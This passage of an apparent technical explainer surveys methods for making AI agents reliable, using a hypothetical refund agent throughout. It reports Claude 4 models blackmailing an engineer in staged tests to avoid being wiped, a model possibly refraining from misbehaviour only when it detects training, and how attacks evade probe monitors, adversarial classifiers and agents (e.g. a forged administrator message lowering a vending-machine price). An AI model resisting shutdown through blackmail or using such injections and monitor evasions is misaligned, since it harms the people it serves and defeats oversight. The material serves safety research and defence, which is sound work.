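The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually proposes an action by picking a policy at random according to these weights. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier input on which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is too far from the current one, the algorithm asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random, regardless of this distance.

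The weights keep the number of mistakes small. The distance check limits the danger of each mistake, because the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation. Together they make the regret and the share of rounds with questions approach zero, but progress can be very slow. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)). With n = 10, halving the bound takes about two million times as many rounds.

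### Irreversible situations

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it does not penalise an agent for reaching a bad situation that the mentor would have avoided. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that cannot start again and whose actions determine what happens next.

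An agent may have to choose between two unfamiliar actions, one leading permanently to high rewards and the other permanently to low rewards. If the agent cannot tell which is which, trial and error cannot guarantee a good result, because the agent cannot undo its first choice.

The 2025 paper compares the rewards that the mentor and the agent collect when they start in the same place and each follows its own path. It proves that the agent's total shortfall can grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. The number of questions also grows more slowly than T. The shortfall grows this slowly because it is at most T + 1 times a version of the catastrophe regret that shrinks towards zero. This version adds up the risks instead of multiplying the chances of safety. Plaut and colleagues think the paper may contain the first formal proof that an agent can earn high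 rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited and high-stakes environment without resets.

The bound on the number of questions is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions. Leaving out the other factors, the bound for a million decisions is about 3% of them when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. The internal representations of language models have thousands of dimensions, so the refund agent could ask about practically every decision without exceeding the bound.

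This is an upper limit for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and a trained language model might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could greatly improve the bounds. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires too much computation.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

The theorems depend on a measure of distance that places two inputs close together only if the same action is safe for both. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to place them far apart.

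The refund agent might receive the message "The manager has approved this refund" or "The manager has not approved this refund". These differ by one word, so a measure based on wording would treat them as almost the same. It would also treat an ordinary request containing an odd phrase as familiar, even if that phrase triggered the unauthorised payment. The algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is still a major open problem, according to the 2025 paper.

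Developers could instead let the language model decide when to ask for help, but it may misjudge this at the same moment that it misbehaves, as happened with Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cyber exercises.

A separate monitor does not rely on the agent's own judgement, but it can also fail under distribution shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes are small classifiers that use the internal activity a language model already produces while processing a request, so they need far less compute than a second language model.

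They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long prompts in which the harmful request came before, after or in the middle of large amounts of computer code. The results for several probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify the requests, were these:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Disguised short attacks missed |
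|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over the prompt | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, using a learned weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% |
| Attention probe, averaging over short windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
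| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. A 500-token harmful request is only 0.05% of a million-token prompt. Using only the highest scores fixes this but causes false alarms on almost half of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

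Both repairs addressed a shift the researchers had anticipated. The chosen probe still missed 42% of the attacks Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, and 26% of those that developed over several turns of a conversation.

Google has since deployed probes based on this work with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested using the probe to decide clear cases and a language model to decide uncertain ones. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the margin of error was wide. But an attack that the probe confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the language model. The combination therefore has the same weakness as the entropy rule, which skipped the payment the model was confidently wrong about.

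### Who can act as the mentor?

Even a perfect detector of cases that need human help is useful only if someone reliable answers in time. An agent handling a refund can usually wait twenty minutes for an investigator and safely do nothing in the meantime, but a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian cannot wait that long.

The theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 large payments a day and its staff wrongly approve one in 10,000. An agent that copied them perfectly would have about a 95% chance of making at least one unauthorised payment within thirty days. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI for the task.

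A stronger language model could answer more quickly and cheaply than a person. GPT-4 wrote replies for Hassan and colleagues, but people checked them before training. Without such checks, a model trained on data similar to the agent's might make the same mistakes and confirm the wrong payment.

This approach also requires the mentor's policy to stay the same. If the retailer cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, a claim made on day 45 still resembles many that the staff approved under the old rule. It would therefore pass the distance check, and the agent would probably pay it without asking for help.

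## Adversarial training: retraining on the failures found

After search and selection, the refund agent's developers have a set of requests that the agent handles wrongly, along with the correct action for each. In adversarial training, they retrain the agent on these cases. This usually stops those failures or very similar ones. Experiments with a story-writing system and programs that play the board game Go suggest that it is much less reliable against failures not found in the search.

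### The min-max objective

Where ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training cases, the ideal form of adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each case:

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and A(x) is the set of altered versions of input x that an attacker could send. The inner maximum is the search for the altered input x′ on which the current model does worst. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst loss.

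Suppose a customer makes an invalid claim. The agent's loss is 0.01, because it will almost certainly refuse. Adding a plea about hardship raises the loss to 0.02, and adding a forged approval raises it to 6. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.01, so this case barely changes the agent, while the min-max objective uses the highest loss, 6.

The formula assumes that y is still the correct answer to x′. That is reasonable for images if the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat. But even a small edit to text can change the correct answer. If the search adds a genuine approval to the claim, the correct action changes from refusing to paying, and training the agent to refuse would make it worse. People therefore need to check the labels before retraining.

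Nobody can compute the maximum over every message that a customer might write. In practice, developers keep a pool P of the failures they have found so far and minimise

(average loss on ordinary cases) + λ × (average loss on P).

The weight λ sets how much the failures count in training relative to the ordinary cases. With a million ordinary cases, 1,000 failures and λ = 1, each failure counts as much as 1,000 ordinary cases. If λ is too small, the agent hardly learns from the failures, but if it is too large, the agent may start refusing large refunds in general.

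### One round, and why the search must start again

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used a simple version of this procedure on models that classify text. In each round they took a random sample of ordinary cases, used the current model to find alterations that would fool it, and added 200 altered cases to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 cases drawn from the pool and the ordinary data, saved the new version and attacked it in the next round.

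Suppose the first search finds 200 cases where the refund agent made an unauthorised payment, nearly all caused by emails forged to look as if they came from a manager. After retraining, the agent refuses all 200 requests. It may have learned to check approvals against the company's records, or only to distrust emails from managers. Rerunning the old cases can't show which rule it learned, but a new search can. If it learned the narrower rule, the search might find that it still pays when the forged approval is in an attached invoice.

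The inputs that maximize the model's loss also depend on its weights, so they change whenever training updates the weights. The old pool of failures therefore reflects the weak points of an earlier version of the model. Developers should still keep those cases, because training only on the newest failures could undo earlier fixes.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) shows this back-and-forth in a language model. The researchers trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next strategy. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could test and revise its attacks.

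When the attacker trained against only one defender, it often used a narrow class of attacks. When it trained against several defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to look for the weakness of each.

### The Redwood Research experiment

Ziegler and colleagues ran their story-writing experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted a system that would almost never fail at a task that people could easily judge but not reduce to a formal rule.

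A language model received three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. A catastrophe occurred when the classifier accepted a sentence that introduced an injury.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 snippets, each consisting of the three sentences and a continuation. Contractors had labelled about 10% of them injurious. The researchers then collected adversarial examples in three ways, retraining as they went:

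- Contractors wrote snippets by hand and submitted those that they considered injurious but the classifier did not. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these snippets. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a software tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. This produced 4,904 examples.

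Many of these examples, including 79% of the paraphrases, turned out to be harmless when labelled in a separate step. The researchers still trained on them, with the correct labels. To make the comparison fair, they removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one, so every classifier trained on 166,210 snippets. About 11% of the last classifier's training snippets were adversarial.

During the attacks, contractors had to bring the classifier's estimated probability of injury below 5%. The finished system used much stricter thresholds, between 0.17% and 0.21%, so it accepted a sentence only if the classifier was about 99.8% sure that it was harmless. These were the strictest thresholds that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged. Filtered sentences won a little over 49% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, counting a tie as half a win.

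The researchers tested four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 (2.4%) were injurious. The final version of the paper reports how many of these each classifier missed. An earlier version by Ziegler and colleagues also estimates how often the whole system would produce an injurious sentence.

| Training data | Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated rate of injurious sentences after filtering | Harmless snippets rejected |
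|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 0.0030% | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 0.0022% | 24.5% |

Filtering cut the rate of injurious sentences from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, an 800-fold reduction, before any adversarial training, mostly because of its strict threshold. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to this rate. The 95% interval was 0 to 0.007% for the first classifier and 0 to 0.0056% for the last. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some story openings lead to so many rejections that the system may draw up to 100 sentences before accepting one. A single missed injury after such an opening counts heavily in the estimate, and the test may have contained too few such cases.

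Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the averages were 20 minutes and 44 minutes (95% interval for the latter: 31 to 67 minutes). The last classifier also resisted most attacks that had worked on earlier ones. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that training had failed to remove.

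In an informal trial, one contractor found failures ten times as fast with the tool, but in the larger comparison the speedup was only 1.5 to 1.7 times.

The strict threshold was practical because the system could always try another sentence, but a refund request usually has only one right answer. If a filter wrongly stopped 25% of a million valid refunds a day, staff would have to check 250,000 requests daily. At twenty minutes each, that would take about 83,000 hours. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold and say it may not work as well on other tasks.

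### What the team concluded afterwards

The team later judged that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first public account had been too positive. It still found failures in randomly sampled stories, and adversarial training had not removed the most blatant failures.

Quick follow-up tests showed that this was because the classifier had not really learned from its adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples kept out of training to be harmless, although people had labelled most examples of this kind injurious. One of the researchers then spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

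The researchers also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. Snippets rewritten word by word with the tool may have telltale signs, and a classifier can learn to reject snippets with those signs without getting better at detecting injuries. Contractors using the same tool would then take longer to find a failure, but the classifier would be as likely as before to miss an injury described in ordinary prose. This would fit the results, in which attacks became harder while the failure rate on random stories did not measurably change.

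They proposed training on the most blatant failures and retraining much more often. Under their instructions, contractors were rewarded for getting the lowest possible score on a snippet that was still injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. In a typical one, a remark hints that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. Frequent updates would have blocked each tactic sooner. They might also have dealt with the problem of style, because once the classifier caught every snippet that looked like an attack, only those that looked like ordinary stories would still get through.

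A third proposal was to change the task. The classifier could cause a catastrophe by failing to understand a sentence, as small models often do. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would be little evidence of whether adversarial training can stop a model from doing harm that it understands. The researchers were more worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre it runs on and feeding false information to its operators. To study something closer to this, they suggested training the story-writing model itself and counting only vividly described injuries as failures. A weak model would then rarely fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill.

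The refund agent could fail by mistaking a good forgery for a genuine approval, or by recognising that nobody has approved the payment and making it anyway. Better reading skills would help it spot the forgery but would not stop it from paying deliberately. The Redwood team thought deliberate failures should in principle be easier to train away, since a model that understands what it is doing only has to refrain. But such a model may also be able to tell when it is in training, and refrain only then.

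One reader noted that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes example when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the researcher had built the example to fool a different model. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long it took to find a failure.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

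Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable model has few failures left to find, because the best programs play far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a board, competing for territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. Every game ends with a definite result, so the labels are not in dispute. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, learned mainly by playing against itself, which already resembles adversarial training.

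In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers by having them play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could see which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but not the network's weights.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

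The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 95% of games even when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

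The attacker lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A rule for requesting help when KataGo was uncertain would therefore have triggered too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

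KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's games against itself began from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used even a modest amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new versions, it won 47% of games, still by capturing a ring.

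In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough defences. They examined later KataGo versions, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. They also ran their own nine rounds of adversarial training, in which 18% of the defender's games were against the latest attacker. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's usual network focused too much on small areas of the board to recognise a ring.

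For each defence, the table gives the results of attackers trained or retrained to beat it. The defender is stronger when it searches more positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | Ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
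| The same, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
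| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Almost all the other attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not reliably protect it from the next.

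Adversarial training still made attacks harder, though not impossible. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, including those from early rounds. The separately trained attack, which used less than 5% as much compute as the defender, worked badly once the defender searched more deeply.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully robust after training against enough different attacks, since defending against any fixed attack takes fairly little compute. The difficulty is finding the attacks. Over their nine rounds, the search used 18 times as much compute as the defence. Searching for harmful changes to a network's internal states, instead of its inputs, might take less. They also suspect that self-play contributes to the vulnerability, because a program that plays only against an equal opponent with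 the same tendencies has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reduced the weakness further by combining the usual kind of network with transformer layers that relate distant parts of the board. The ring attack succeeded 23.91% of the time against this network, compared with 70.44% against a similar network without those layers. But the test used 24 existing games from Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance to the old attack. The vision transformer's results show how much a retrained attacker can change the success rate.

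A fraudster attacking the refund agent would be at some disadvantage compared with these researchers, because the retailer could limit the number of attempts and hide the agent's internal probabilities. But the agent accepts free text, which allows far more variety than moves on a board. Hiding the model also wouldn't fully protect it. The ring attack, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

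### What larger models change

The Redwood classifier had only 304 million parameters, so a larger model might have learned more from the same examples. Howe and colleagues tested this with models from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of their tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The main attack appended ten tokens to a text, choosing them to make the model give the wrong answer.

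Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not others. In recognising positive film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller.

Adversarial training worked quickly at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust, but they used more compute in total because each round required more. This trade-off may suit the refund agent's developers, since each example takes twenty minutes of an investigator's time.

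Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. But no model became reliably robust to tokens added at the beginning. A refund agent trained to reject forged approvals at the end of messages might still accept one in the first line.

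Attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. For a model of fixed size, the relationship was roughly

attacker's compute ∝ (defender's compute)^s, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every size tested. As models grew, though, the compute needed for attack rose relative to that needed for defence. If that trend continued, defence would eventually need less compute than attack, but this is an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers and one main type of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger language models took more compute to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree.

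### Adversarial training of GPT-5.6

Language models trained on a limited set of attacks tend to learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI responded by generating attacks on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the whole reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

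GPT-Red trained on attack exercises adapted from ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web or reading email. It could usually alter only one piece of outside material, such as a web page or the body of an email. It earned a reward if the defender did something harmful, such as sending out private data. It earned nothing if it broke the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. In a test on a real system, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI agent that ran a vending machine to cut the price of an item to 50 cents. A forged approval sent to the refund agent would work in much the same way.

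OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. To test how well the training carried over to new attacks and tasks, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one set of tasks from each area, and all attacks on advanced coding agents, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. It also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

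In another test, GPT-Red attacked the model directly and could revise its attacks after seeing the responses. Its success rate fell with each new OpenAI model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI's products have other safeguards that the test left out. But if a fraudster could make 25 independent attempts on the refund agent, each with a 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved.

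Adversarial training can also make a model refuse too much. In the GPT-Red exercises, defenders earned rewards for completing the original task as well as for resisting the attack, so refusing everything was a poor strategy. The smaller experiments found little harm to ordinary performance. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. The Redwood classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets with or without adversarial training, which suggests that the strict threshold caused those rejections. But a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of whether an agent will turn away honest customers whose requests look unusual, so the refund agent's developers would need to measure that separately.

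The Go results also suggest a harder test for GPT-5.6, which is to continue training GPT-Red against it and measure how far the attacker's success rate rises above 4%. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the original test, but OpenAI had trained it only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo also looked safe against the original ring attack until researchers retrained the attacker against the defended version.

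## Training data that repairs more than the tested failures

KataGo's repeated defeats showed that adversarial training can repair one failure and leave close variants of it in place. After finding a failure, developers have to decide what to train on, and the best training cases may look nothing like the ones that failed. They also need a way to tell whether a repair is general or fixes only the tested cases.

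Anthropic provides the most detailed public account of such a repair, involving its Claude 4 models, which resorted to blackmail in staged tests in 2025.

### The Claude 4 blackmail case

In one of these tests, the model reads a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the company leaders' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models that blackmailed Kyle often wrote that their actions might count as blackmail, then argued that their goal mattered more.

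Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- The behaviour carried over from training in other abilities.
- Safety training had a gap, so Claude had not learned how to act in such situations and fell back on patterns from pretraining.

The researchers concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for its behavior in the blackmail test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot, but in the test the model had an email account and acted alone. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often goes.

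Some evidence for this comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude. Safety training had shaped a character named Claude, and under another name the model seems to have relied more on what it learned in pretraining.

The researchers also tried to change those earlier patterns directly. They took a base model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories did not focus on blackmail or similar dilemmas.

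Misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received no special preparation, which is evidence that safety training was not encouraging the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about training in other abilities, because the run used only harmlessness exercises. Fixing the behaviour also does not prove what caused it, because extra training can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause.

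### Showing the right action and explaining it

For most of their repairs, Kutasov and colleagues measured Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypot tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included it.

In their first attempt at a repair, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

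They then generated new responses to such scenarios with an extra instruction in the prompt. The best version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, reject deception, and argue openly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 saw only the scenario and the improved response. The actions were the same as before, but the responses now discussed the model's ethical obligations instead of merely passing over the chance to misbehave. (This discussion was part of the visible answer, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning.)

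The most efficient dataset contained no scenarios like the tests. In it, users ask Claude for advice about ethical dilemmas they face. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automatic shutdown that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only small, reversible measures.

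| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with better reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with better reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The subject of the advice data explains little of its success. Claude drafted each user's question, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Misbehaviour was 2% when the questions weren't revised, which was within the margin of error, but 19% when the answers weren't rewritten, almost as high as with no added training.

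For the refund agent, similar data might show it advising an employee who wants to approve a friend's refund without permission. Such training could make the agent less willing to make a payment it knows nobody has approved, but it would not help it recognise a forgery.

### How training on the test hides the problem

Suppose the refund agent faces ten equally common kinds of dilemma and misbehaves in 20% of cases of each kind, but its developers test only one kind. If they train on that kind until the agent always passes, the test result falls from 20% to zero, but the overall rate falls only to 18% because the agent still misbehaves in 20% of cases of the other nine kinds. The test result is then no longer an accurate estimate of the rate for those nine kinds, as it was before training.

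Anthropic also found that training on scenarios like the honeypot tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour in those tests, but not in a broader automated audit whose cases the researchers had kept out of training. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The experimental model trained on advice to users had the best overall result in the audit.

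Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). It is a poor fit for blackmail, which they regard as one symptom of a wider failure.

A test can also lose its value once other developers know about it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the published blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and none of four models took the harmful action under ordinary step-by-step prompting. The paper attributes this to how long the scenarios have been public and calls for harder, less public ones. New scenarios can still expose failures, as Anthropic found in summer 2026 when it simulated other workplaces.

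### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the model about the character they wanted it to have before any chat training. Claude wrote documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed its constitution, and stories about AIs that act on the constitution's principles. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts to show their reasons as well as their actions.

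A large collection of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% of runs. The improvement added to the gains from other methods and lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness exercises. The rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to the largest size tried, about 350 million tokens.

Models with better knowledge of the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But their answers differed depending on whether researchers asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe. Opus 4.5 still showed this difference, so it may not fully identify with the character that Anthropic describes.

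In another repair, researchers kept the harmful requests in Anthropic's harmlessness exercises but varied the system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Most of the original exercises had contained a harmful request with a brief system prompt or none. With the changes, misbehaviour in the honeypot tests fell faster during training. The post's introduction calls this reduction substantial, but its results section calls it small but significant.

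The refund agent's developers could try this with little work. If their safety examples are all plain conversations, they could make the payment tool available in them, even where the right response doesn't use it.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, do not fully understand why several of the methods work, and warn that other companies might get different results. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but they say their audits cannot rule out that it would take catastrophic action in some situations. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, and some later models still attacked real companies in the 2026 cyber tests.

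### A3: an agent that designs the repair

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated much of the work of choosing training data. Their agent starts from one example of a failure and works out which other requests might cause it. For the refund agent, a cycle could go as follows:

1. Developers supply a case in which the agent paid because of a forged approval email. A language model describes what seems to have caused the failure, which becomes the first hypothesis.
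2. A3 forms new hypotheses, each with at most two changes from an earlier one. The forged approval might appear in an attached invoice, or in French.
3. For each hypothesis, Bloom writes 20 harmful requests. A3 then replaces the harmful part of each to make a harmless partner, such as the same invoice with a genuine approval. It measures how often the agent pays wrongly and how often it refuses wrongly, and uses the results to choose more hypotheses.
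4. A3 sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses, preferably those most unlike the rest. Perhaps no case involving a telephone transcript enters training.
5. A3 fine-tunes the agent on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless partners and ordinary tasks. After each attempt it changes the training settings and the weight of each hypothesis, then tries again.

The harmless partners matter because an agent trained only on forged invoices could learn to refuse every invoice. The held-out hypotheses test whether what the agent learned applies beyond the variations in its training data.

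Zhang and colleagues used A3 to try to reduce three kinds of failure in the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B: agreeing with users' false claims (sycophancy), taking sides on political questions, and giving in to prompts that combine several jailbreaks. They aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on ability tests, and as few wrongful refusals as possible.

For sycophancy, the repaired model failed on 5.3% of harmful requests from held-out hypotheses and overreacted to 1.1% of the harmless ones. The held-out set probably contained about 110 harmful requests, so 5.3% is roughly six failures. On a public sycophancy test, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, which is still far above 5.3%. The held-out hypotheses came from the same agent that wrote the training cases, so they may have been easier than cases from elsewhere.

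Zhang and colleagues compared A3's adaptive cycle with a simpler method on the combined jailbreaks. For the simpler method, they generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst replies, rewrote those replies and trained the model on them once. The model still failed on 12.7% of held-out cases. On cases like those in training, it failed 19% of the time and wrongly refused 8.3% of harmless requests. The researchers attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive choice of cases and its reweighting of the data, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

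The repair transferred poorly to another model. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a fixed data mixture, with the settings that suited Qwen, cut its score on a broad knowledge test from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided most of this damage by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary data, but that left only 15% for the repair, and sycophantic failures fell by just over two percentage points. The researchers recommend mixing safety data into a model's general training instead of adding it afterwards.

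### Agents that invent training methods

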